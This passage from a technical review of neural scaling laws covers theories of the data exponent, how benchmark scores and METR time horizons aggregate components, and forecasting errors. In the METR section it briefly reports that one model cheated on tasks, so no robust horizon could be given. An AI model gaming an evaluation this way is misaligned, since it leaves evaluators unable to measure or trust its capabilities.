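*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* predicts the data exponent from two exponents measured in the text, g and b. The uncertainty H_n about the next token after n tokens of context falls toward its limit as n^(-g), and correlations between tokens n positions apart weaken as n^(-b).

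With D tokens of training text, random noise in an estimated correlation is about D^(-1/2). A model can detect a correlation only if it is stronger than the noise, so the longest useful context n* satisfies

(n*)^(-b) ∝ D^(-1/2), or n* ∝ D^(1/(2b))

If the model quickly learns to use everything within that range, its reducible loss is about H at n* minus the limit of H:

L − E ∝ (n*)^(-g) ∝ D^(-g/(2b))

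The researchers measured b by counting pairs of tokens. They estimated g from the losses of their best-trained models at different context lengths, and several other architectures gave similar values.

| Text | g | b | Predicted exponent | Measured, five smallest datasets | Measured, all datasets used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (simple generated stories) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.149 to 0.175 |
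| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 0.132 to 0.155 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

For TinyStories, doubling the useful context takes about 3.4 times as much data and removes about a fifth of the reducible loss. The formula's prediction matches the learning curve well, even though none of its constants were fitted to that curve. The measured exponent drifts below the prediction as larger datasets are added, possibly because the useful context approaches the longest context the model accepts.

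A second test uses the separate learning curves for each context length n. The theory predicts that these curves coincide when the loss is multiplied by n^g and the amount of data is divided by n^(2b). They nearly did in most experiments. The exception was a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, whose curves aligned best with b between 0.6 and 0.7. Those values would imply an exponent of 0.23 to 0.27, yet the model's average loss still fell with the predicted exponent of 0.185.

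Neither the fits to the learning curves nor the estimate of g subtracts a floor, so the comparison is still a fair test of how the amount of useful context grows with data. But 0.185 and 0.141 are slopes of the total loss, and the exponents of the reducible loss are probably larger.

The tests also cover only a few tens of tokens of useful context. In WikiText the correlations have a different slope beyond about 32 tokens, so under the theory the exponent should change once models can use longer contexts. The researchers leave open whether the theory applies to trillions of training tokens and contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

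In this theory, the loss reduction is also a sum over components, with context lengths in place of tasks. The n-th token of context reduces the loss by an amount proportional to n^(-(g+1)) and becomes useful when D reaches about n^(2b). The total gain still to come at a given D is proportional to D^(-g/(2b)). The derivation from skill frequencies has the same form, with gains proportional to k^(-(a+1)) and thresholds proportional to k^(a+1). For TinyStories, the thresholds rise as n^1.76 and the gains fall as n^(-1.325), so the data needed for each extra token of context grow faster than its benefit shrinks.

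### Grammar, geometry and percolation

Data can contain both common and rare patterns without their frequencies setting the exponent. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* generated sequences from an artificial grammar with several levels, where rules expand each symbol into a group of symbols at the level below. At one level, the rules' frequencies followed Zipf's law. When the task was to identify the top symbol, the error eventually fell with Hutter's exponent, a/(a+1). For next-token prediction, the rule frequencies changed the details of the curve but not its overall slope.

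This is because next-token prediction improves in stages, one for each level of the grammar. If a symbol has m possible expansions, learning each further level takes about m² times as much data and reduces the loss by a roughly constant factor. Stages spaced this way produce a power law even without Zipf's law, which only smooths the steps. Real language is less regular than this grammar, but the result weakens any argument that derives the exponent for language models directly from word frequencies.

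The oldest of these theories derive the exponent from geometry. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) describes the work of Sharma and Kaplan, and later Bahri and colleagues, who assume that the data lie on a smooth surface of dimension d within a much larger space. A network approximates the target function in small pieces, and the error falls as N^(-c/d), where c is at least 4 for networks built from linear pieces. With c = 4, d would have to be about 12 to give the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34, and about 53 to give the 0.076 of Kaplan's 2020 study. The theory is hard to apply to the random graphs because their nodes are separate tokens that lie on no obvious surface.

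Spectral theories derive the exponent from how fast the variation in the data decreases from one direction to the next. Examples include Bi and Calhoun's kernel regression and the linear attention in the experiments of Peng's group. Like task-mixture theories, these theories add up many components. Their main weakness is that most assume fixed features or linear models, whereas language models learn their own features.

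Brill tries to explain where a power-law list of skills could come from. He treats possible inputs as points on a grid and randomly links neighbors that the same rule can handle. Percolation theory, which studies such random links, shows that cluster sizes follow a power law at a critical density of links. In six or more dimensions, the kth-largest cluster has size proportional to k^(-2). If each cluster is a skill, then a = 1, and the exponents are 1 in model size and 1/2 in data. Above the critical density, a single cluster dominates and the geometric theory applies instead.

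The predicted exponents are larger than the 0.35 and 0.37 of the refitted Chinchilla law. Brill measures model size in effective degrees of freedom and does not specify how to convert these to parameters, so only the data exponent is directly comparable. His experiments used small artificial datasets from percolation simulations.

### What each theory predicts

The theories differ most clearly in what should happen to the exponent when something other than scale changes. The first two rows are the mixture explanations from earlier sections. The random-graph experiments have no row because Barkeshli and colleagues don't propose a formula for the exponent.

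| Explanation | Different training text | Different architecture | Different evaluation weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of skills | Changes if skill frequencies do | Data exponent stays the same | Changes if rare skills gain enough weight |
| Sum of unequal power laws | Can change at any finite scale | Can change | Changes now, but not in the limit |
| Universality | Stays the same if predictions are peaked | Stays the same unless softmax or the role of layers changes | Stays the same |
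| Text statistics | Changes with g and b | Stays the same for networks that learn quickly within the useful context | Changes if g differs in the new test text |
| Geometry | Changes with the dimension of the data | Changes with the kind of approximation | The part with the highest dimension dominates in the end |

Liu and Gore use the term "universality class" in nearly the opposite sense from *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*. Liu and Gore expect many kinds of text to share one set of exponents. In the statistical theory, many architectures share an exponent, but each kind of text has its own.

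The measurements in earlier sections don't consistently support one side. Liu and Gore would expect the small differences between varieties of English and the nearly equal compute exponents of code and general text. Code's model-size exponent of 0.49 fits less well, though that estimate may be too high. The low exponents for images are weaker evidence against universality, since a model may be much less certain about the next pixel than about the next word.

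### How much of the conflict is real

The sharpest numerical conflict is between a data exponent of one third and the values of 0.14 to 0.19 from text statistics. The loss floor explains part of this gap. An exponent of one third would look like 0.185 if the floor made up 44% of the total loss, and like 0.141 if it made up 58%. But the floor's share grows as the loss falls, so the slope on a log-log plot should decline steadily. The TinyStories slope declined somewhat, but the WikiText slope showed no clear decline, so the floor probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

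The experiments also measure different losses. The statistical theory concerns the best loss a model can reach with a limited amount of text when model size and compute are not constraints, while the one-third law concerns the loss after a single pass through new text. This difference can explain why the slopes differ over a limited range, but not why they would still differ as the amount of text grows without bound. Unlimited compute still allows a single pass, so the best loss from D tokens can't be higher than the single-pass loss of the same model. If the single-pass loss approached the floor as D^(-1/3), the best loss would have to approach it at least as fast. If both laws are meant for the same text and the same floor, at least one must therefore stop holding at some scale.

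Liu and Gore suggest that the smaller exponents describe early training, when predictions are still flat, and that the one-third law applies later. If so, the exponent of the reducible loss would rise with scale. A fixed sum of power laws can't produce such a rise, so observing one, with a reliable estimate of the irreducible loss, would be good evidence for their view.

The random-graph results conflict less with the statistical theory than they seem to. In a random walk, the next node depends only on the current one, so a longer context doesn't improve the prediction. The loss then depends on how fast the model learns within the context it already uses, and the theory doesn't predict the exponent for that learning from the data.

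### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would use text with a known loss floor, such as text generated by a Transformer, which assigns a probability to every token it produces. Averaging the negative logarithms of those probabilities over a large sample gives the floor directly, without enumerating every possible sequence. Barkeshli and colleagues considered the entropy of such text infeasible to compute and estimated it from their fits instead.

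Researchers could generate several such texts, all with peaked predictions but with very different values of g/(2b), and train the same architecture on each. Universality predicts that 22% of the reducible loss remains after a hundredfold increase in data, whichever text they use. The statistical theory predicts 43% for a text with a g/(2b) of 0.185. Researchers would need to run both single-pass training and training with unlimited passes to separate the effect of the text from that of the training regime. Repeating the runs with an output layer that doesn't use softmax would test the proposed cause of the one-third law.

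Another test needs no new training. The Pythia checkpoints are public, and their training data contains many kinds of text. Researchers could fit the time exponent separately for code, encyclopedia articles and legal documents, using differences in loss between checkpoints to remove each floor. If Liu and Gore are right, the exponents should all be near one third, with different coefficients. Clear differences between the exponents would mean that the single exponent fitted to the average loss reflects a mixture.

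## From loss to benchmark scores and task length

Most forecasts concern what a model will be able to do. Researchers measure this with benchmark scores or the length of the tasks a model can complete. Both measures combine many components, as the average loss does, but they combine them differently, and this can change which components determine the trend.

### Questions of different difficulty

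A benchmark score is usually the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Suppose that the chance of solving question i follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of scale:

P_i(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(-k(z − d_i)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, k is the steepness of the curve, and d_i is the difficulty of question i, the value of z at which a model solves it half the time. The score is the average of these curves. Its slope at any scale depends on how many questions have difficulties near that scale, just as the slope of the loss depends on the distribution of learning times.

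The table compares two hypothetical benchmarks with k = 3, which means the chance of solving a question rises from 10% to 90% over about 1.5 orders of magnitude of compute. One benchmark has difficulties spread evenly between 10^20 and 10^26 operations. The other has half its questions at 10^21 and half at 10^25.

| Training compute | Score, even spread | Score, two clumps |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 4% | 2% |
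| 10^21 | 17% | 25% |
| 10^22 | 33% | 48% |
| 10^23 | 50% | 50% |
| 10^24 | 67% | 52% |
| 10^25 | 83% | 75% |
| 10^26 | 96% | 98% |

The even spread gives a nearly straight line that rises about 17 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The two clumps give two rises with a plateau between them. A forecaster who extended the first rise in a straight line would predict 93% at 10^24, where the true score is 52%. Someone who looked only at the range from 10^22 to 10^24 might conclude that scaling had stopped working. Both columns describe the same models, so they differ only because of the choice of questions. The slope of a real benchmark trend also depends on both the questions and the models.

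### How regular benchmark trends are

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had used a simple exponential formula to convert pretraining loss into scores. Scores improved smoothly, as the formula requires, on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, fell with scale, changed direction or jumped suddenly. The 39% measures how often the formula fits closely, not how often a forecast for a larger model succeeds. We would expect a sudden jump if all of a task's questions were about equally difficult, but a mixture of rising curves can't explain a falling score.

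Some of the irregularity depends on the setup. Lourie and colleagues found that ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, where at least three had clearly different trends. For example, scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in the other. The text used to measure the loss matters too. To reach the same score on CoQA, a question-answering test, models trained on one web collection appeared to need a lower loss than models trained on another. The order reversed when the researchers measured the loss on computer code instead of web text. The reversal is an effect of evaluation weights, because the same models have a different average loss on each kind of text.

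Loss tracks benchmark scores more closely when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites evidence that, in that case, pretraining loss corresponds to capability even when model size, architecture or tokenizer changes. The correspondence is probably approximate, though, because Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* that, at the same training loss, smaller models sometimes scored higher than larger ones on an exam benchmark, and the learning-rate schedule affected scores on school mathematics.

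### Why average loss doesn't fix average accuracy

Benchmark accuracy is hard to predict from mean loss partly because the same mean loss can give different accuracies. If a question has one correct answer and the model's loss on that whole answer is L, the model gives it with probability e^(-L), so accuracy is the average of e^(-L) over questions. Suppose half of the questions have a loss of 0.1 and half have a loss of 3.9. The mean loss is 2 and the accuracy is 46%. If every question had a loss of 2, the accuracy would be 14%.

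Xu and colleagues therefore group questions that improve in similar ways. They gave each question 100 times to each of a series of small models, recorded how often each model solved it, and clustered questions with similar records. If the answer loss within a cluster follows a power law plus a floor, its accuracy is approximately

y(C) = g + (1 − g) exp(-a C^(-b) − c)

where C is compute, g is the accuracy from guessing, and *a*, b and c are constants. The approximation works only if the losses in a cluster are similar. For a mean μ and a small variance σ², the error is about e^(-μ)σ²/2. The paper prints this correction as σ²/(2μ), which is more than three times too large for a cluster with losses of 1.5 and 2.5, but the fitted formula leaves the term out.

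The researchers then extrapolated the clusters that were clearly improving, averaged the predictions, and used a smooth curve to convert that average into a score for the whole benchmark. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the average error over eight benchmarks was 1.55 percentage points. This is good evidence that separating questions by difficulty helps. The weak point is the conversion, which assumes that the discarded questions keep a stable relationship to the others. In the two-clump example, results from small models would provide no information about when the harder clump starts to improve.

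### Methods that separate skills from models

Other methods use published scores instead of new training runs. In an early example, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks. Three underlying factors accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores, and the first alone for nearly 80%. They interpreted the three factors as general ability, reasoning and programming.

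Within a model family, the main factor rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and an S-shaped function converted the factors into scores on harder tests. The method predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. Larger models are better at nearly everything, which is enough to make scores correlate strongly and produce one dominant factor, even if skills improve at different rates.

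In *Sloth*, Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2025) model scores on 12 benchmarks as determined by a few hidden skills, such as reasoning and following instructions. Model families differ in how efficiently they turn size and data into each skill. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) give a related method a firmer statistical basis and add prediction intervals. They argue that the 2024 approach fitted too many separate coefficients and predicted poorly. On their 12 benchmarks, patterns specific to each skill described the results better than a single shared law.

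*Item Response Scaling Laws*, by Truong, Tu and colleagues, models performance on individual questions. Its method comes from educational testing, where statisticians estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. With 6,612 model checkpoints and 37,682 questions, the method needs about 44,000 numbers, one ability per checkpoint and one difficulty per question, instead of up to 249 million for every pair. It gives more reliable scaling estimates when researchers can use only a limited number of test questions, and the estimated abilities carry over to other benchmarks that measure the same thing. This works only if a model's ability has much the same meaning on every question, so the method would work less well on a set of questions that mixes skills with different growth rates.

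Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, instead estimated the score that the best models reach at a given amount of pretraining compute. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve in log compute to the score that only 2% of models exceed after further training. At 10^24 operations, this score is 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems. The share of newer models below the curve differed from the intended 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a prediction that ignored compute. These errors are in the share of models rather than in scores, so they can't be compared with the 1.55 points of Xu and colleagues. The test also covered only the range of compute spanned by the older models.

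The curves were stable over time on four of the six benchmarks, but the attainable mathematics score kept rising at fixed compute. This could come from better training methods or from training data that resemble the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models from before and after November 2023. At equal compute, the newer ones scored 7 points higher on MMLU's exam questions and 19 points higher on school mathematics. Fine-tuning every model on the same practice questions shrank both gaps to half a point. A benchmark trend over time can therefore reflect training data that have become more like the benchmark.

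### EdgeBench and the S-curve of an average

The same question about averages arises when an agent, a model that works on a task by itself with software tools, improves during a single attempt. *EdgeBench* (2026), by ByteDance's Seed team, covers 134 tasks in areas such as scientific research, software engineering, formal mathematics and games. Five models worked on each task for 12 hours, three times each. Progress on single tasks was irregular, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs. But the average of the best scores reached by time t closely followed

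S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

This is an S-curve in the logarithm of time. S_max is the highest attainable score, t_mid is the time at which the average score reaches half of S_max, and β is the steepness. The curve explained 99.8% of the variance on average, and the fit improved steadily with the number of tasks averaged.

The close fit is weak evidence for any particular mechanism. The researchers propose that every solved part of a task helps the agent solve neighboring parts. If x is the solved fraction and all parts help one another equally, x grows in log time at a rate proportional to x(1 − x), which gives exactly this curve. The same curve would also arise if the agent solved each part independently, in a single step, and the logarithms of the solution times had the right bell-shaped distribution. Three other S-curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points on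 a 100-point scale, compared with 0.39 for the preferred curve and 0.72 for a straight line in log time.

*EdgeBench* also tests whether early scores can predict later ones. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the average scores for the remaining 5.5 hours with an error below one point for all five models. That is a success, but the forecast extended to less than twice the time used for fitting. It also predicted an average over all the tasks, so it doesn't show that anyone can predict when an agent will make a breakthrough on a particular task.

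### How METR measures task length

The best-known measure of task length is the 50% time horizon, which the nonprofit evaluator METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with results for new models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which its success rate is 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs to do the task.

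METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each model attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for cheating. The analysts then fit a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

P(success at length ℓ) = 1 / (1 + (ℓ/H)^k)

Here H is the horizon and k is the steepness. Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, yet among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The curve is gradual partly because it averages over tasks the model always solves and tasks it never solves.

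METR has struggled to add long tasks as fast as models have improved. METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. About five weeks later, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The next notable estimate was at least 16 hours, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five tasks were that long, and METR could give no robust figure for the later GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' November update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

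The time horizon's growth rate is better established than its current level. Cotra writes that the horizon doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the plot before its November update. The update showed that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

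ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying every human time by the same number shifts the trend line without changing its slope, so only an error that varies with task length affects the doubling time. For example, if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, the measured times would understate the length of those tasks, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the plotted trend. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias.

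Task difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 models to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models will appear to improve unusually fast when they enter the 2-to-30-minute range, but recent models are well past it, so it can't explain their short doubling time.

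### Different kinds of work

METR mostly uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can grade. Its researchers found similar exponential trends in other domains, but with time horizons at very different levels. They expect horizons for all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. If every domain has the same doubling time, the combined trend is still exponential despite the differences in level.

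*WeirdML Time Horizons* gives some support for similar rates. On a separate set of machine-learning tasks, the horizon doubled every 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8). Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 38 hours on these tasks, about three times its horizon on METR's. This is not strong evidence that the horizons differ between the two sets, because the intervals overlap and a language model estimated the human times for the WeirdML tasks.

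Open-ended work may be different. Newsroom America reports that in the November update, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show lower performance but don't establish slower improvement. If nearly every attempt fails, the success rate may not have started to rise yet.

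*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that time horizons also grow more slowly on AI companies' internal work than benchmark extrapolations suggest. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores to match METR's scale were 33 times the horizon OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times Google's. These ratios are weak evidence about growth because they compare an extrapolation with measurements on different tasks. But from June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one. Four months is a short period, but if the difference lasted, the choice of tasks would be decisive for forecasts.

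### Two task families in one horizon

Suppose that a model's horizon is 60 minutes in each of two task families, and that it doubles every 4 months in the first and every 12 months in the second. A suite contains equally many tasks from both families at every length, and the success curves are equally steep. Pooled success is one half when success in the fast family exceeds 50% by as much as success in the slow family falls short of it. Because the curves are symmetric in log length, this happens halfway between the two horizons on a log scale:

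H = √(H_fast × H_slow) = 60 × 2^(t/6) minutes

where t is the time in months. The pooled horizon therefore doubles every 6 months. The last column of the table gives the length at which pooled success is 80%, if the 80% horizon in each family is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

| Months | Fast family, 50% | Slow family, 50% | Pooled, 50% | Pooled, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
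| 12 | 8 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours | 52 minutes |
| 24 | 64 hours | 4 hours | 16 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 36 | 512 hours | 8 hours | 64 hours | 5.1 hours |

The pooled 80% horizon falls behind, doubling about every 10 months in the last year. An 80% success rate requires solving many of the slow family's tasks, so this horizon ends up growing at the slow family's rate. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, which is some evidence that its suite doesn't mix families with such different growth rates.

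The horizon also depends on the exact balance of tasks. If the success curves are very steep, a model after 24 months solves nearly all of the fast family's tasks and almost none of the slow family's at any length between 4 and 64 hours, so pooled success is close to 50% over that whole range. The horizon is then near 64 hours if slightly more than half of the tasks come from the fast family, and near 4 hours if slightly less than half do.

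Now suppose the slow family contains only tasks shorter than an hour. Once models can reliably do those, all the remaining failures are in the fast family, and the horizon doubles every 4 months. This could happen in a real suite if most of the long tasks were ones a computer can grade and models improved faster on such tasks. Adding long, open-ended tasks could then lower the measured horizon and slow its growth without any change in the models.

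### How averaging decides which component dominates

A general formula covers these cases. Let y_i be a measure of capability in component i that rises at the relative rate g_i, and combine the components as

M = (w_1 y_1^p + w_2 y_2^p + …)^(1/p)

M grows at the average of the rates g_i, weighted by each component's share of the sum in brackets. The fast-growing components gain share if p is positive and lose it if p is negative. The growth rate of M changes at p times the variance of the g_i, by the same derivation as for power laws.

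Averaging losses corresponds to p = −1, with each loss equal to 1/y_i, and gives the flattening described earlier. As p approaches zero, M becomes the geometric mean, the shares stay fixed at the weights, and growth stays constant. Adding up growing outputs corresponds to p = 1. For the two task families, the choice produces very different trends:

| How one combines the two horizons | After 24 months | After 36 months | Doubling time over that year |
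|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 1/H, as with losses | 7.5 hours | 15.8 hours | 11.3 months |
| Average of log H | 16 hours | 64 hours | 6.0 months |
| Average of H | 34 hours | 260 hours | 4.1 months |

Which rate of improvement to use depends on the question. If a project needs both kinds of work in sequence, their times add, and the kind that speeds up more slowly eventually takes nearly all of the total. If the two kinds produce separate outputs of equal value per unit, total output follows the kind that speeds up faster. An average benchmark score fits neither case because each question can contribute at most one full mark. Its slope depends on the questions that models are just beginning to solve, whichever skill they test.

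## How far mixture effects should change capability forecasts

A forecaster who extends an average loss curve can go wrong in at least five ways, and unequal exponents are probably the least serious of them. The errors are easier to compare when expressed as factors of compute. For example, with the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.178, if the true reducible loss is 10% above the forecast, the forecaster has in effect overstated compute by a factor of 1.7.

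The table assumes that the forecaster fits a curve over a hundredfold range of compute and extends it over another hundredfold, that the extension covers two years, and that a quarter of the total loss is reducible.

| What goes wrong | Size of the error | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The training recipe improves | 9- to 36-fold compute | Too little progress |
| The link from loss to capability changes | About half a year of progress | Either |
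| The formula is wrong | 1.8- to 2.9-fold compute | Often too little progress with a floor, too much without one |
| Slow components run out | Up to 100-fold compute | Too much progress |
| Components have different exponents | 1.05- to 1.7-fold compute | Too much progress, or too little with a fitted floor |

Running out of slow components ranks fourth because it is so far only a possibility. In the worst case, there is nothing left to learn beyond the point where the data end, and the next hundredfold increase in compute brings no improvement. This could happen even if the fit is good, so a forecaster can't use the loss curve to estimate how likely it is.

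### The error from unequal exponents

Suppose that the local exponent falls by δ with each tenfold increase in compute. An analyst draws a straight line through the two ends of a range of m decades on log-log axes and extends it for n more. The line is steeper than the curve at the last data point by δm/2, and the curve flattens by a further δn/2 on average over the forecast. The true reducible loss therefore exceeds the forecast by a factor of

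10^(δn(m + n)/2)

If the fit covers two orders of magnitude and the forecast extends two more, the forecast is off by a factor of 10^(4δ). The measured gap between STEM and humanities implies a δ of about 0.001 and an error of 0.9%, equivalent to about a 5% difference in compute. The set of exponents with the widest spread, for six human languages, implies a δ of 0.010 and an error of 10%.

The error grows roughly with the square of the range. With four decades fitted and four forecast, the same two values of δ give errors of 4% and 45%. Mixtures can therefore matter for very long forecasts, but only if components differ as much as the fits for those six languages suggest. The exponents from those fits depend heavily on the fitted floors. Adding a floor to the formula can also reverse the direction of the error, as in the two-component example.

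### What extrapolation tests have found

Researchers can measure the error from a wrong formula directly by hiding the largest runs from the fit. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues did this in 2022 for several formulas, including one of their own:

(ε − ε_∞) / (ε_0 − ε)^α = βx^(-c)

Here ε is the error at scale x, ε_∞ is the floor, ε_0 is the error from random guessing, and c is the exponent. If α is zero, the equation is the usual power law plus a floor. With a larger α, the curve can start almost flat, near ε_0, and follow a power law only at larger scales.

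One test used an artificial task in which a fifth of the labels were wrong, so the lowest achievable error was known to be 20%. The usual formula worked only without the smaller datasets, while the new one worked with them too. A slow start can therefore distort an estimated exponent even when the data contain no mixture.

In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Caballero, Gupta and colleagues proposed a more flexible curve that smoothly joins several power-law segments. They reported considerably more accurate extrapolations than earlier formulas had given. Each break adds three constants, for its position, its sharpness and the change in slope. But data that end well before a sharp break contain no information about it, so the formula can fit an unexpected break after it has been observed more easily than it can predict one.

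Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 language models to fit a law they call Farseer. They compared pairs of runs with the same model size, one with √2 times as much data as the other. The difference in loss fell as a power of the amount of data, but the exponent was smaller for larger models. Their fitted formula gives exponents of 0.46 for 100 million parameters, 0.31 for one billion and 0.19 for 10 billion.

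The next table compares these tests with those by Videau's group. Errors are percentages of the total loss, and the last column refers to each study's new formula.

| Test | Range extrapolated | No floor | Power law plus floor | More flexible formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabdulmohsin, language models | 2-fold | 1.5 to 2.3 | 0.06 to 0.19 | 0.03 to 0.19 |
| Alabdulmohsin, translation | 2-fold | 17 to 26 | 1.3 to 5.6 | 1.0 to 3.0 |
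| Li, Farseer | Up to more than 10-fold | | 2.68 | 0.50 |
| Videau, own models | Well beyond the fitted grid | | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Videau, second set | Well beyond the fitted grid | | 2.5 | 2.3 |

In the 2022 tests, most of the improvement came from including a floor on the loss. The newer results show that a floor isn't enough when model size and data both change. If a quarter of the loss is reducible, errors of 2.68% and 5.2% in the total are about 11% and 21% of the reducible loss, equivalent to changing compute by a factor of 1.8 or 2.9. Li and colleagues found that the Chinchilla formula predicted too low a loss for models trained on little data and too high a loss for those trained on a lot, so it would be too pessimistic about models trained on far more data than usual.

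This error doesn't look like the effect of a simple mixture. If every domain followed its own Chinchilla formula, with its own exponents, the terms that depend on data would still add up to the same function of D at every model size. The data exponent therefore couldn't change with model size the way it does in Farseer. Components that compete for a model's capacity could produce such a change, but so could many other things.

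Accuracy also falls quickly as predictions move further from the fitted range. When Li and colleagues fitted Farseer to models with up to 5.4 billion parameters, the error for models with 6.4 billion was 0.06%. When they used only models with up to 1.9 billion, the error was 0.6%. But for a model with 25.1 billion parameters, far outside the fitted range, the error was only 0.47%.

But as model size grows without bound, the formula's predicted loss falls to about 0.002 bits per character, and no model can predict text that well. A formula can therefore pass a demanding test of extrapolation and still be useless for estimating the lowest achievable loss.

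### Adding up separate forecasts

Mixtures would be clearly useful to forecasters if summing separate curves for the components predicted the performance of large models better than fitting a single curve to the total. Xu and colleagues provide only partial evidence for this, because their benchmark forecasts extrapolated only the questions on which performance was already improving.

The comparison by Schaeffer and colleagues is more direct, but it concerns repeated attempts rather than larger training runs. Separating the problems also gave a clear benefit only on artificial data.

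A direct test for pretraining would be to choose a list of domains, fit a curve to each domain's loss on small models, sum the curves using the evaluation weights, and compare the resulting prediction for a larger model with the prediction from a single curve. Both methods should use equally flexible formulas, because otherwise the comparison would mostly measure the benefit of extra constants.

The advantage of modeling the mixture may be hard to detect. With the measured gap between STEM and humanities, ignoring the mixture adds an error of about 0.9% of the reducible loss over two decades, or around 0.2% of the total loss. This is less than half of Farseer's average error. Separate fits also require estimating a floor for each component. If all of these estimates are too high, their errors add up, and the combined forecast could easily be worse than the simple one.

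### Why an exponent can't carry a forecast across recipes

All these tests keep the training recipe fixed, meaning the architecture, the optimizer, and data selection and preparation, but frontier developers keep changing it. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 training operations, and many used far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's essay. Some of those models advanced the frontier.

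Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* defines software progress as a shift of the curve that relates training compute to capability. A better recipe reaches the same level with less compute. If it needs g times less, then

L − E = A(gC)^(-a)

In this simple case, the new recipe has the same exponent as the old one. But if an analyst plots successive generations of models, g and C both change from one point to the next. The slope then depends on how fast each of them grows:

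slope = a × (1 + growth rate of ln g / growth rate of ln C)

If efficiency and compute both grow sixfold a year, the slope of loss against compute on a log-log plot is twice the exponent, or 0.356 instead of 0.178. If compute stays constant, efficiency gains still lower the loss, but the slope is undefined. Someone who applies an exponent measured under the old recipe to a planned increase in compute will miss these efficiency gains.

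Estimates of annual growth in efficiency vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about sixfold, somewhat higher than earlier work. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the earlier standard estimate as about threefold a year for pretraining between 2012 and 2023, and estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025.

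These numbers measure slightly different things. MIRI estimates how fast the compute needed to match an *existing* level of capability falls, and it includes post-training. It also draws its trend line through the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones. Even the two lower estimates amount to 9-fold and 36-fold over two years, a larger difference than any error a mixture is likely to cause in that time.

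A new recipe can also change the exponent, because some techniques help large models more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token and are unrelated to mixtures of tasks. In this example, the technique cuts compute by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and 4 at 10^25.

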